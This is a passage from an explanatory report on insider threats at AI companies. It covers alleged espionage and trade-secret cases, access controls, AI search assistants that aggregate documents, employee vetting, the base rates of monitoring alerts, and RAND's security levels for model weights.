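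Apple built much of its case on messages people sent on Apple-issued devices. In one, Liu allegedly wrote "LOL" about finding that he could still reach the network storage. Apple's evidence against OpenAI as an institution is weaker, and its claim that OpenAI's leadership approved a pattern of misconduct goes well beyond what two employees did. OpenAI replied that it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets" and was still reviewing the suit in mid-July.

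### The forum intrusion of 2023

Early in 2023, before the alleged bugging, a hacker got into OpenAI's messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. He did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to two people cited in *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, The Star's reprint of a New York Times article.

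Although the hacker was an outsider, the intrusion shows why companies care about how much any one employee's account can read. Researchers write on a forum much as they talk in a meeting, mentioning what worked, what failed and what they plan to try. Anyone who gets in can collect those remarks without touching the model weights. A forum also preserves years of conversation in searchable form.

How OpenAI noticed the intrusion has not been reported. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but did not inform the FBI or the public. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information, and they believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The company reached this view of his identity without help from the agencies best placed to check it. The public learned of the intrusion from a newspaper in 2024, and no charge has been reported.

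After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking other information. He called the dismissal politically motivated, while the company said his security concerns had not led to it.

Three years later, OpenAI reported the conference-room recorder to the FBI. Its choices therefore help explain why one incident became a criminal case while the other remained a rumour among employees for a year.

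News coverage can also make unlike cases look alike. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) lists the OpenAI bug alongside a Russian charged with stalking staff at Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments. Stalking is a crime against the people followed, and a conviction would not establish that anyone took a secret or worked for Russia, though following employees may be a first step towards recruiting or threatening them.

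### What known cases can and cannot show

Ding, Li and Liu each had, or allegedly had, a new job or company to take the material to. Prosecutors say a Saudi venture was pursuing Alfozan. A career move is probably a common motive, so a company should look closely at what people copy shortly before they leave.

The timing is less certain evidence than it looks, because companies tend to examine an employee's logs when he resigns. They are therefore more likely to catch someone who copies files in his last week than someone who copied them two years earlier and stayed. Copying files also leaves records that remembering a conversation does not. The known cases would therefore include many departing employees who had copied files, even if most secrets left in people's memories.

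For the same reason, the cases can't show how common such acts are. The public learns of an incident only if someone detects it and someone then discloses it. Take the five incidents at OpenAI, Google, xAI and Apple, and suppose for the sake of argument that all the allegations are true. If companies detect half of all incidents and half of those become public, the total is

5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 20

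If they detect a tenth and a tenth of those become public, it is

5 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 500

Both sets of rates are invented, and the five known cases are consistent with either. OpenAI knew about the forum intrusion for more than a year before the public did, which suggests that disclosure can't be taken for granted. Apple similarly argues that its findings are "the tip of the iceberg", because it can search only the devices it issued. Its evidence is limited in that way, but the limit doesn't establish that there is more to find.

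Public cases can also make the problem look bigger than it is. xAI and Apple compete with OpenAI, and a lawsuit can embarrass a rival or discourage employees from joining it. Prosecutors can also overreach, and seven of the economic espionage convictions on record in February 2026 no longer stand.

Official statistics are a poor measure of how often people spy or eavesdrop. TRAC, a research organisation that compiles federal enforcement records, listed three prosecutions in fiscal year 2026 under *Agents of foreign governments*, a count that ran only to May 2026, and one under *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited*. Such small numbers depend heavily on which charges prosecutors choose. They also leave out civil suits, like those against Li and Liu, and employees who were quietly dismissed.

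## How AI companies limit what employees can see and where they can go

A company cannot make employees forget what they have read, so it has to decide beforehand who can read it. Under the need-to-know rule, employees can see information only if their current task requires it, whatever their rank. Least privilege applies the same rule to computer accounts and sets permission separately for each action. An engineer may need to run a program without reading its code, or to read a file without changing it, so her account should have only the permissions her work requires.

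Some employees have to handle files they don't need to read. An administrator who makes backups, for example, must be able to copy the company's files but doesn't need to know what they contain. The company can give him encrypted files and leave the key with somebody else.

Both rules are easier to apply if the company divides its information into compartments, so that a thief who gets into one still has to get into the next. Compartments protect a file much better than they protect what people write about it elsewhere. The hacker who read OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 never reached the code of its GPT models, as Digital Trends notes, but he could read what employees had written about the technology.

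### Granting access and taking it away

Before an AI company can decide what an employee may see, it has to classify its information by how much harm a leak would do. For example, a company might ask an engineer to spend three weeks repairing the software that feeds text to an unreleased model. It might open the repair manual to all staff, the software to engineers on the project, and the results of the model's training runs to an even smaller group.

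The rest of the procedure applies only to information marked as sensitive, so a company that marks too little leaves important information outside it. But if the company marks everything as secret, employees have to bend the rules to do ordinary work, and they soon ignore the labels on the documents that matter.

Next, whoever is responsible for the information names the people who need it. The engineer needs the software and some sample text, but not the training results, although they would probably interest her. The head of another department doesn't need the results either, and someone has to be willing to refuse him access.

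The company then grants her access that expires after three weeks unless someone renews it. The end date matters because people rarely ask to lose a permission. Without an end date, an engineer who has worked on six projects in four years can probably still open the files of all six, even though each grant was reasonable when her manager approved it.

The system logs which files an employee's account opens, changes or copies. A log doesn't stop a theft, and it helps only if somebody reads it in time. According to xAI, nobody did in Xuechen Li's case.

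If she finishes early, the company should remove her access that day, because she no longer needs the information. Removing her access to the folder may not be enough, since she may still belong to the project's chat channel, have a copy of the software on her laptop, or be logged in on a second machine. Apple's allegations against Chang Liu involve a failure to remove access.

Employees also have to believe that the company will enforce the rules. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI parted with three researchers who, it said, had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information. This is OpenAI's account, but it suggests that the company had such protocols before the bugging case became public and was prepared to lose researchers over them.

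### How much a shorter list helps

A simple calculation shows why companies bother. Assume that each person with access to a secret has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, and that one person's leak has no bearing on anyone else's. The rate is invented. The chance that a given person does not leak is 0.9999, so the chance that at least one of *n* people leaks is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

This comes to about 39% for a secret open to 5,000 people and about 0.5% for one open to 50, so a risk too small to worry about in a single employee becomes serious across thousands.

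Compartments limit how much a leaker can reveal, but they don't make employees more reliable. If a company with 5,000 employees has 100 secrets and gives each one to a separate group of 50, the chance that someone leaks something is still 39%. But a typical leak now exposes one secret, whereas one leaker could give away all 100 if everyone could read everything.

The calculation fits accidents better than espionage. Carelessness strikes more or less at random, so fewer readers means fewer chances for someone to mistype an email address. A recruiter chooses his targets. Suppose he can approach 50 employees a year, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of agreeing to help him. If all 5,000 employees know the secret, he can approach any 50 of them, and the chance that at least one agrees is

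1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

Cutting the list to 50 takes the company a lot of work, but if he knows who those 50 people are, he approaches them and his chance of success is exactly the same.

Restricting access helps a great deal if someone trying to recruit an insider doesn't know who is on the list. He then has to approach 50 of the 5,000 employees at random. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of knowing the secret and a 1 in 100 chance of agreeing, so his overall chance falls to about 0.5%. The names on the list therefore need protection too. They can leak through job titles on networking sites, conference talks, or a restricted folder whose member list any employee can view.

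Keeping the list of people with access very short helps even if a recruiter has the list. With only ten people to approach, his chance of success is about 10%. The company can also warn ten people about recruitment attempts in much more detail than it could warn thousands.

Leaks are not really independent, either, because a bitter dispute over the company's direction or a round of dismissals could make many employees more willing to leak in the same year. If everyone's chance of leaking rose to 1 in 1,000, the widely shared secret would have an over 99% chance of getting out, and the one shared by 50 people about a 5% chance. The shorter list still helps a lot, but the earlier figure of half of one per cent assumed a calm year.

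More people can often learn about the project than the 50 on the list. The list may leave out the administrators who run the server, the assistants who print the slides, and the colleague who hears about the project over lunch, so a company that counts only the people it meant to tell will underestimate its risk.

### Reuters' investigation of OpenAI

At OpenAI, some employees thought the lists were far too long. In Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (early November 2026), five people familiar with the company's practices said that staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Employees took these concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away convinced that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

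The employees argued that the controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Their main example was OpenAI's monorepo, a single repository that in effect gave anyone with access to it most of the company's code.

Restricting access to parts of a company's code is harder than restricting access to documents, because programs depend on one another. An engineer who changes a shared component may need to see every program that uses it to avoid breaking some of them. A company can hide a launch plan from her while barely affecting her work, but hiding half the code could make her job much harder. This is a reason to keep some code widely accessible, but it hardly justifies keeping sensitive projects there too.

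If OpenAI keeps the model weights and much of its most sensitive work outside the monorepo, as it said in its reply, it already applies need-to-know where a leak would do the most damage. OpenAI did not say in that reply how many people can access the separate repositories. A repository open to 50 people and one open to 2,000 could both have strict controls, in the sense that nobody gets in without approval.

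The two sides disagree less about the research documents once kept on GitHub and Slack, since one of the five sources confirms that OpenAI has tightened access to them. An insider's confirmation is stronger evidence than a spokesperson's assurance alone, but neither shows how extensive the restrictions are.

Three sources said that researchers' changes to the internal tools they use to test models did not always go through regular security reviews, according to the news site Radar Digital (2026). Such a tool usually needs permission to run the model it tests. A careless change could therefore let someone bypass the controls on the model, even if nobody's own permissions changed. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

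Two of Reuters' sources said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, recently took charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems. One of them said that in August he reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers, who keep its services running, to improve its security infrastructure, AsiaOne reports. OpenAI gave a similar figure, saying that 25% of its *product* engineers took part in its previous "security sprint", an effort to find and fix weaknesses. The two accounts probably describe the same effort, with someone having confused "product" and "production".

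OpenAI's staff found the recorder at the end of September, so the discovery cannot have prompted a reassignment in August. The company had already decided by August that its security needed a lot of work.

On November 2, the day before Reuters published its report, OpenAI announced another security sprint. It wrote that its own teams and researchers from Cathedral Systems, a security firm, will use OpenAI's models "to challenge our defenses". It also plans to more than quadruple what it pays outsiders who report critical flaws. These measures should make it harder for someone to exceed his permissions. They do much less about permissions that are already too broad, because an engineer with such permissions can open sensitive files without exploiting a flaw.

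OpenAI's leaders endorse narrower access in principle. In *The Defender's Window*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, writes that it embraces least privilege and is designing systems in which several independent controls must fail at once before anything catastrophic happens. If two controls each fail one time in a hundred and their failures are unrelated, both will fail only one time in ten thousand. But an insider whose job gives him a legitimate way past both can make them fail together. The controls are independent against him only if different people have to approve access through each one.

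Reuters' five sources are anonymous, and people whose warnings management ignored may remember the company's habits as worse than they were. Some of the warnings also date from when OpenAI was a much less attractive target than it is now. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote under his own name that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", but he was describing the industry's incentives, not what any particular employee could access.

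No one has shown that these practices led to the alleged bugging. Even strictly limiting which code each employee could see would not have stopped a microphone behind a television. The two stories overlap only in the AI tool that OpenAI gave its staff to search the company's documents.

### When an AI assistant does the searching

Companies used to have some protection because documents were hard to find. Suppose an employee has permission to open 200,000 documents, and five of them, read together, reveal a secret negotiation. If she read one document a minute for eight hours a day, she would need more than 400 working days to read them all. A keyword search would help only if she guessed the right words, and people who write about a secret deal often use a code name.

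An AI assistant removes most of that protection. Software first indexes the company's documents. When an employee asks a question in ordinary language, the assistant searches for passages related in meaning, even if they use different words, and combines them into an answer. It can search again if the first results suggest a better query.

Suppose she asks which country the company's executives are about to do business in. One calendar shows that three of them will be away in the same week. A request for visa letters names a country, a catering order mentions a visiting delegation, and a draft slide gives the price of a data centre but not its location. None of the people who wrote these documents thought they were disclosing anything. Each document may deserve its low classification, but an answer that combines them deserves a higher one.

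Alfozan's alleged searches about Saudi Arabia raise a question about access controls as well as about his guilt. If he had permission to open everything the staff tool found, the controls worked as designed and still let him gather information that no one may have intended an engineer on the product team to have.

The assistant may also summarise a document that an employee could not have opened herself, if the company lets it search with an administrator's permissions instead of hers. Companies can prevent this by checking the employee's permissions before the assistant retrieves anything. Telling the model not to reveal secrets is a much weaker safeguard, because the secret is already in the text the model is working from, and a clever question may draw it out.

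Even an assistant that follows permissions correctly turns up files that were shared too widely by mistake. Someone who meant to share a salary spreadsheet with two colleagues in 2023 may have shared it with the whole company, and nobody may have noticed for years because nobody came across the link. The mistake did little harm until a search tool made the file easy to find.

Fixing the combination problem is harder. A company can keep some categories, such as executives' travel or dealings with governments, out of the general index and let only a small group search them. It can also label each answer as strictly as the most restricted document it draws on, so that a summary of restricted files doesn't end up in an open chat channel. Strict labels would not protect the negotiation in the example, because all the sources were harmless. To protect it, someone has to decide in advance which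 questions are sensitive, and a company with many projects will miss some.

The assistant also helps investigators, because its users type out what they want to know, whereas a list of opened files leaves investigators to guess why someone opened them. Prosecutors could describe the alleged searches in some detail, so the assistant or another system at OpenAI presumably kept a record. But an innocent employee may ask the same question as a spy, and a cautious spy can split a question into smaller ones that attract less attention.

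AI agents make limiting access even more important, because they can read thousands of files during a task and act on what they find. An agent that runs under an employee's account usually starts with all of her permissions, including many that the task doesn't require. Under least privilege, it would get its own, narrower set. For example, an agent that repairs the text-feeding software needs access to that software and a place to test it, but it doesn't need access to the executives' calendars.

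### Badges, zones and escorts

The procedure for files also works for rooms. The company groups its rooms into zones by what people discuss or keep in them. Visitors might be allowed into the lobby, all employees into the general offices, and only a project's staff into the rooms where they work on it. For each zone, someone names the people who need to go in, and their badges open its doors until a set date. Badge readers log each badge used, and the company cancels the permission when the work ends.

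A badge reader identifies the badge rather than the person carrying it, and people hold doors open for colleagues. A turnstile that admits one person at a time makes it harder to follow someone in, and it makes the entry log more reliable because each person has to scan a badge. It doesn't stop someone from using a borrowed badge unless a guard or camera also checks their face.

Cleaners and electricians have to enter rooms but don't need to know about the work done there, so an employee usually escorts them. The escort stays with them throughout and makes sure that nobody has left plans on the whiteboard. An escort who waits in the corridor without watching them adds little security beyond a name in the visitor log.

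Unlike someone who closes a file, someone who leaves a room can keep access to it by leaving a device behind. An executive conference room therefore needs protection even when it is empty, because locking it only during meetings doesn't stop someone from planting a device beforehand. If the FBI's account of the October 5 footage is right, the rule against Alfozan entering the room did not keep him out that day. But OpenAI already knew about the recorder by then and may have wanted to see who came back for it.

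OpenAI now separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and what the Financial Times calls "tented spaces", according to Constantin's account of the newspaper's report. Private and public meeting rooms are in different areas with different access rules. This addresses the problem with the executive conference room, because employees going to ordinary meetings no longer have a reason to be near the sensitive rooms. Footage of someone loitering there would also be more suspicious. The account appeared almost two months after staff found the recorder and doesn't establish whether the separation was already in place in September.

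Meta has gone further with its Superintelligence Lab, the group that builds its most advanced models. The lab has a building in Menlo Park, California, that other staff cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, which makes this a strict form of need-to-know. A separate building is easier to guard than a corridor because anyone who doesn't work there stands out. But it is a single large zone unless Meta divides it further, and the researchers a recruiter most wants to meet may already work there.

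Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict access controls and that it vets and monitors its staff. Outsiders can't tell from this short statement how many people can reach Claude's weights, how long their access lasts, or whether a badge that opens the front door also opens the boardroom. Companies have good reason to keep such details private, so their absence is no sign that the controls are weak.

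## Vetting employees and detecting misuse

Access limits and vetting (checking people's backgrounds before trusting them) are meant to prevent harm. Activity monitoring, room searches and reports from colleagues help a company detect harm once someone has started causing or preparing it. A company needs detection even if its prevention is good, because it has to let some employees see its secrets, and access limits don't stop them from misusing what they are allowed to open.

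In 2024, KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, sent a laptop to a new IT worker who turned out to be a North Korean with a fake identity. The worker tried to install malicious software on the laptop, but KnowBe4 detected and stopped the attempt, according to Forrester's *Insider Incidents Can Happen To Anyone*.

### What a background check can reveal

When a company vets a job applicant, it mostly checks what she has said against outside records. It can confirm her identity, degrees and previous jobs, and look for criminal convictions. This catches people who lie about their past, but it reveals very little about what an honest applicant will do in three years.

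AI companies attract applicants who lie about who they are. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the filing that Anthropic made before its stock-market listing in November, in which it told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". Anthropic reported this as something that had already happened, whereas many of the risks companies list in such filings are only possible ones, included partly so that investors can't later complain that they weren't warned. A company can get into legal trouble for telling investors something false. The quoted sentence doesn't include the number of applicants or their identities.

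An impostor who uses the identity of a real person with a clean record will pass a check of that record. The company also has to confirm that the person who turns up for work is the person in the documents, for instance by comparing their face with their passport photo in person. This is harder with remote employees.

The allegations reported so far do not include Alfozan lying about who he was, so an ordinary background check in July 2025 would probably have raised no alarm. It could not have found the "100" he allegedly sent to a Saudi royal ten months later.

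CPNI (2021), then the UK government's protective-security agency, distinguishes people who take a job in order to do harm from staff who become a threat later. Checks at hiring work mainly against the first group. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a study for the US Department of Defense, reports that such people are rare, and Martin and Mercer likewise reported that they are a minority of known insiders.

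The record of American spies shows how much a check at hiring would have to predict. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, used public sources to study 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences. Of the 67 who began after 1990, 60% volunteered and somebody recruited the other 40%. Foreign intelligence services did 60% of that recruiting, while family and friends did the rest, so foreign services recruited only about a quarter of the 67:

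0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

Volunteers most often began by contacting a foreign embassy. To keep them out, an employer would have had to guess which applicants would one day contact one. The proportion of volunteers may be different at an AI company, where a foreign recruiter can openly offer an engineer a well-paid job.

Anthropic's filing also warns that competitors and state-backed actors could put pressure on employees after they join. A company can only detect that pressure by paying attention to people it has already vetted.

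### How a security clearance differs

A US security clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information. The government decides who gets one, and a company can't obtain clearances for its staff simply to protect its own trade secrets. Applicants fill in a long form about their relatives abroad, finances, drug use and past addresses, and lying on it is a crime. Investigators can interview people who know the applicant and search government records that a private employer can't see. Officials then weigh the findings against 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, finances, alcohol and the handling of protected information.

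The government also keeps checking people after clearing them and requires them to report certain foreign contacts. Many companies check employees only once, before they start work. If Alfozan had held a clearance, he would probably have had to report his conversations with a member of a royal family who was trying to recruit him. But normally only US citizens can hold one, and he was a permanent resident. An AI company that copied the citizenship rule would lose many of its researchers and might break discrimination law.

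Clearances do not stop every spy. The Washington Times (2008) reported that nine of the spies in the then 11 most recent American espionage cases held clearances. Three of the nine had hidden parts of their past or used false identities or documents to get them, while the other six had apparently passed without such deception. These figures do not show that vetting is ineffective. Most people with access to classified secrets have clearances, so most spies will have one even if the process rejects many bad candidates, and nobody can count the spies it turned away.

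Jaros and colleagues tested the 13 guidelines more directly by breaking them into 75 specific warning signs and looking for each one in the behaviour of 83 people before their arrests. All 83 were later convicted of taking Defense Department material or pleaded guilty to it. The most common signs concerned foreign ties, loyalty to another country, personal conduct and the handling of protected information. Signs involving money, alcohol, drugs and sex were among the least common.

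The result for protected information is partly circular, since anyone who takes secret documents home has mishandled them. The result for money is more useful, because money was the most common motive in the study, yet few of the 83 people studied had shown the financial problems that investigators look for. Checking engineers' debts will miss one who is financially comfortable but wants to be rich.

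### What monitoring software records

MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, described an experiment that shows how much an employer can log. Its researchers recorded what participants did on their computers during the week in which they carried out a task, the week before and the week after. Sensors logged their applications, files, emails, instant messages, printing, web browsing, log-ons, network activity and clipboard use, producing more than 10 terabytes of data. The researchers also asked participants to explain their decisions, then compared malicious participants with benign ones to find suspicious patterns in how people search for and collect information.

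This experiment is valuable because it included benign participants, whereas a study of convicted thieves can't show how often honest people do the same things. But the malicious participants didn't risk prison, so they may have tried less hard to hide what they were doing than a real thief would.

Monitoring software usually looks for behavior that differs from an employee's own past behavior or from that of colleagues who do similar work. Nisos, a company that sells insider investigations, gives as examples changes in the tone of someone's messages, the projects she opens and the volume of files she transfers. Suppose an engineer normally opens 40 files a day in two projects, and one day she opens 900 in six. She may be stealing them, or her manager may have asked her to find every program that uses a faulty component.

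A patient thief can stay below such a threshold. Linwei Ding uploaded two thousand pages over eleven months. Spread evenly, that would have been only eight or nine pages each working day. The software may even come to classify steady theft as normal for that employee.

Counting files would also have missed the searches that prosecutors describe at OpenAI, because a few typed questions about meeting rooms and Saudi ministers are too little activity to stand out. Software that reads the questions could flag them, but it could also flag innocent ones.

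An alert normally goes to a security analyst, who looks for an innocent explanation before anyone confronts the employee. The employee may have changed projects, for example, or someone may have approved the data transfer. If the analyst finds no such explanation, he might bring in a lawyer, the personnel department and perhaps the employee's manager, and the company might suspend the employee's access while they investigate.

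An employee's manager is the wrong person to ask about suspicious activity if he is involved in it. Michael Robinson, a security analyst who examined 15,000 legal cases and 1,000 instances of misconduct, found that threats often come from executives and high-performing employees, according to This Week Health's *Insider Threats Often Originate with Top Executives, According to Large-scale Analyses* (2025). Legal cases probably exaggerate this, because a company has more reason to sue a vice-president who took the product plans than a junior employee who took a few slides. Still, a company's security staff need a way to report an executive without going through that executive's office.

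### Why most alerts are false

Even a very good detector will mostly flag innocent people if few employees are thieves. Suppose that two of a company's 5,000 employees are stealing from it. A detector catches 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented. The company can then expect:

True alerts: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

False alerts: 4,998 × 0.01 ≈ 50

Share of alerts that are correct: 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 50) ≈ 3.5%

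The company gets about 50 false alarms and two true ones, so a flagged employee is almost certainly innocent, even though the detector wrongly flags only 1% of innocent employees.

The alerts are still useful. An alert raises the probability that an employee is a thief almost ninetyfold, from a base of 0.04%. That is enough to justify having an analyst discreetly review the records, but far from enough to justify a dismissal. For half of its alerts to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about one innocent employee in 2,800.

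The burden also depends on how often the detector runs. If it flags 1% of innocent employees every week, the company gets about 2,600 false alarms a year, while the number of thieves is still two. At two hours per alert, that is 100 hours of work a week, enough to occupy two and a half full-time analysts who almost never find anything. They will start to close alerts quickly, including any raised by real theft.

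A second check helps a lot if it relies on different evidence. Suppose the company applies another, equally accurate test to everyone the detector flagged. On average, about 1.6 thieves and 0.5 innocent employees remain, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining suspects are guilty. However, the two tests together catch 81% of thieves, down from 90% with the detector alone. These figures assume that the tests make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. An engineer fixing a fault at midnight before a launch may be flagged both for working odd hours and for opening unusual files.

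The company can also watch a smaller group more closely. Suppose 100 employees have just resigned and one of the two thieves is among them. The original detector, applied to those 100 people, produces on average 0.9 true alerts and about one false alert, so nearly half of its alerts are correct. This is a good reason to examine the logs of people who are leaving, but doing so would not catch the other thief, who has not resigned.

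### How insiders come to light

Public evidence shows more about what could have exposed insiders than about what actually did. Jaros and colleagues studied 83 cases with arrests after November 1985 and convictions or guilty pleas by the end of 2017. Two researchers independently coded each case from public sources, then compared their results. In 32 of the cases (39%), other people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. Nearly a quarter of the thieves had told someone other than an accomplice or foreign handler what they were doing.

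These are large numbers for people who were committing serious crimes, and they suggest that colleagues and friends can know things that no log contains. But people who notice something may not report it. Witnesses also find it easier to remember someone's strange behavior after they have read about the arrest.

Sixty-five of the 83 (78%) had shown at least one of ten warning signs, including worrying remarks, signs of planning and major life events. Many honest people also go through a divorce or complain about their boss, but the study covers only people who took something, so it can't show how many honest employees have the same signs. If one in ten does, about 500 innocent people in the invented company would attract suspicion along with one or two thieves.

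*New Zealand's Security Threat Environment*, a report by the country's security service, NZSIS, likewise finds that insiders have often been under pressure or acting out of character. It describes how changes in a government employee's personal life affected their judgement. The employee told neither colleagues nor managers for fear of looking bad, and eventually misused privileged access to another agency's system. Employees will report fewer such problems to a company that punishes them for doing so.

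Writing a duty to report into a code of conduct may not be enough. In a discussion from the British security research centre CREST, *In Pursuit of Insider Risk*, Ros Searle presents research suggesting that formal codes can help people excuse their own bad behaviour if the company doesn't back the codes up in practice.

The cases at Google and xAI point more towards technical checks, but this may partly reflect how cases are selected. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) limits its statistics to US incidents that have public information and did not end in a dismissal or an out-of-court settlement. Most come from federal criminal courts. Such collections are therefore likely to miss incidents that began with a colleague's suspicion and ended in a quiet resignation.

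Computer monitoring does not detect people carrying material out of the building, which was the most common method among the people Jaros and colleagues studied. They usually used something ordinary, like a bag or a briefcase. Brian Regan, who was arrested in 2001, took more than 20,000 pages out in his gym bag. In 1985, a commission recommended that the Defense Department make all bags subject to search at its buildings. The department did not adopt the idea, presumably because more than 25,000 people pass through the Pentagon every day. Jaros and colleagues instead recommend random searches and fewer places where people can print or copy critical files.

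A hidden microphone falls into the same blind spot, so a company has to look for it by hand or with special equipment. *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, reports that OpenAI's staff found the conference-room recorder during a routine sweep. If so, a scheduled search found the recorder after the rule against entering the room had failed to keep it out.

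The speed of the discovery is harder to interpret. If a company sweeps a room every 30 days and someone plants a recorder at a random moment, the chance of finding it within two days is

2 ÷ 30 ≈ 7%

With weekly sweeps, the chance is about 29%. OpenAI may sweep that room very often, or it may have been lucky. Sweeps also miss a recorder that someone brings in before a meeting and takes away afterwards. That could be how a person made dozens of recordings, as prosecutors allege, without anyone finding a device sooner.

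### Security teams at AI companies

Before the alleged bugging, OpenAI had an insider-risk team whose job was to keep details such as model weights from reaching outsiders. Relaying a report by The Information, a technology news site, Zafar writes in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* that the company laid off some of the team's members in 2025. OpenAI confirmed the changes and said that it faced a wider set of threats as it grew. Those threats could justify replacing specialists in one kind of theft with people who have other skills, but the company may also have simply been cutting the team. Without knowing how many people left and who replaced them, we cannot tell whether OpenAI was watching its staff less closely when Alfozan joined.

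In August 2025, a month after Alfozan started, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas as its global head of corporate security after his nearly 24 years at the FBI. Constantin also relays a Financial Times report that the company has hired from the CIA. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications.

Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching for threats among its own staff. In 2025 it also set up an advisory council on national security, whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. The internal-risk roles are more relevant to detecting misuse, because an advisory council is unlikely to monitor individual employees.

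Former intelligence officers know how a recruiter finds someone with a grievance and how a first favour leads to a second, so they are probably good at training staff to recognise an approach. But they no longer have the legal powers they had in government. A company can search its own systems, but it can't get a warrant for an employee's private phone or ask a friendly foreign intelligence service about the employee's contacts. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors made the alleged messages with the Saudi royal public.

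OpenAI also reportedly uses ChatGPT to look for leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a February 2026 report by The Information, which cited one unnamed person. When a news article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a version that can search company documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. It finds files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

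This search avoids part of the base-rate problem because the company already knows that something has leaked. The tool produces a list of suspects who could open the document, which is useful if there are 12 of them but helps very little if there are 2,000. Narrow access therefore makes leaks easier to trace as well as less likely.

The tool is also better suited to catching people who talk to journalists than to catching spies. A foreign ministry that obtains OpenAI's negotiating position has no reason to publish it, so the security team would have no article to start from. After the discovery in September, OpenAI had a recorder to start from instead, and it says its models helped trace the device.

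A system that can search everyone's messages would be very valuable to a dishonest member of the security team or a hacker who took over a team member's account. OpenAI therefore has to restrict who can use the system, log their searches and have somebody outside the team review them.

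## What published standards ask AI companies to do about insiders

Researchers, governments and AI companies have published standards for AI security, and several mention insiders. Most focus on the theft of model weights. A recorder in a conference room captures speech instead, so it is useful to check whether each standard would cover a conversation in a meeting room.

### RAND's five security levels

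Much of the vocabulary comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sorted attackers into five groups by skill, time and money. They described five security levels, each of which should stop one group and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What they might spend on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 |
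| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies doing routine work | up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states pursuing a top priority | up to $1 billion |

Insiders first appear at level 3. They also matter at levels 4 and 5, because a state can recruit, pay or threaten an employee as part of a larger operation. Nevo and colleagues advise companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, cut the number of people who can reach them, and run an insider-threat programme.

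Putting employees in the same group as criminal syndicates is convenient but rough. An insider starts with access that a syndicate might need months to get, so the size of a budget is a poor measure of the danger. Recruiting an engineer with a grievance may also take no money at all, while a million dollars might not be enough to tempt a rich one.

All five levels concern weights, so a company could in principle reach level 5 even if its executives' meetings leaked regularly, as long as nothing said in them would help someone steal the weights.

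RAND has since tried to fill part of that gap with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which applies the same approach to technical secrets, or "algorithmic insights". The paper lists 44 ways of attacking them and proposes five "insight security levels" to match the five groups of attackers. It also notes that some insights can escape through "a brief conversation or an observed screen".

This passes the meeting-room test most clearly, but only for some meetings. Executives who discuss a cheaper way to train a model are discussing an algorithmic insight, but that isn't true when they discuss what a foreign ministry wants from the company, which a spy might care about more. According to the complaint, meetings in the OpenAI room covered both kinds of subject.

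The new levels also impose no requirements, and RAND calls its framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive." A company can use it to work out what would stop a given attacker, but must decide for itself which attackers to worry about. RAND published it on July 20, 2026, ten weeks before OpenAI's staff found the recorder, so companies had little time to act on it.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), by other researchers, begins to turn level 5, the top of RAND's original scale, into detailed requirements for data centres. Data centres are the right place to start for protecting model weights, but executives seldom meet there, so the requirements would not cover most of their meetings.

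It is hard to tell which level any company has reached. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says this is "not publicly stated anywhere" before giving a personal estimate. The speaker also says that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, though the practice was already becoming less common. If so, those companies have not followed RAND's advice to centralise weights. It is easier to find out which levels companies are aiming for.

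### Anthropic's excluded insiders

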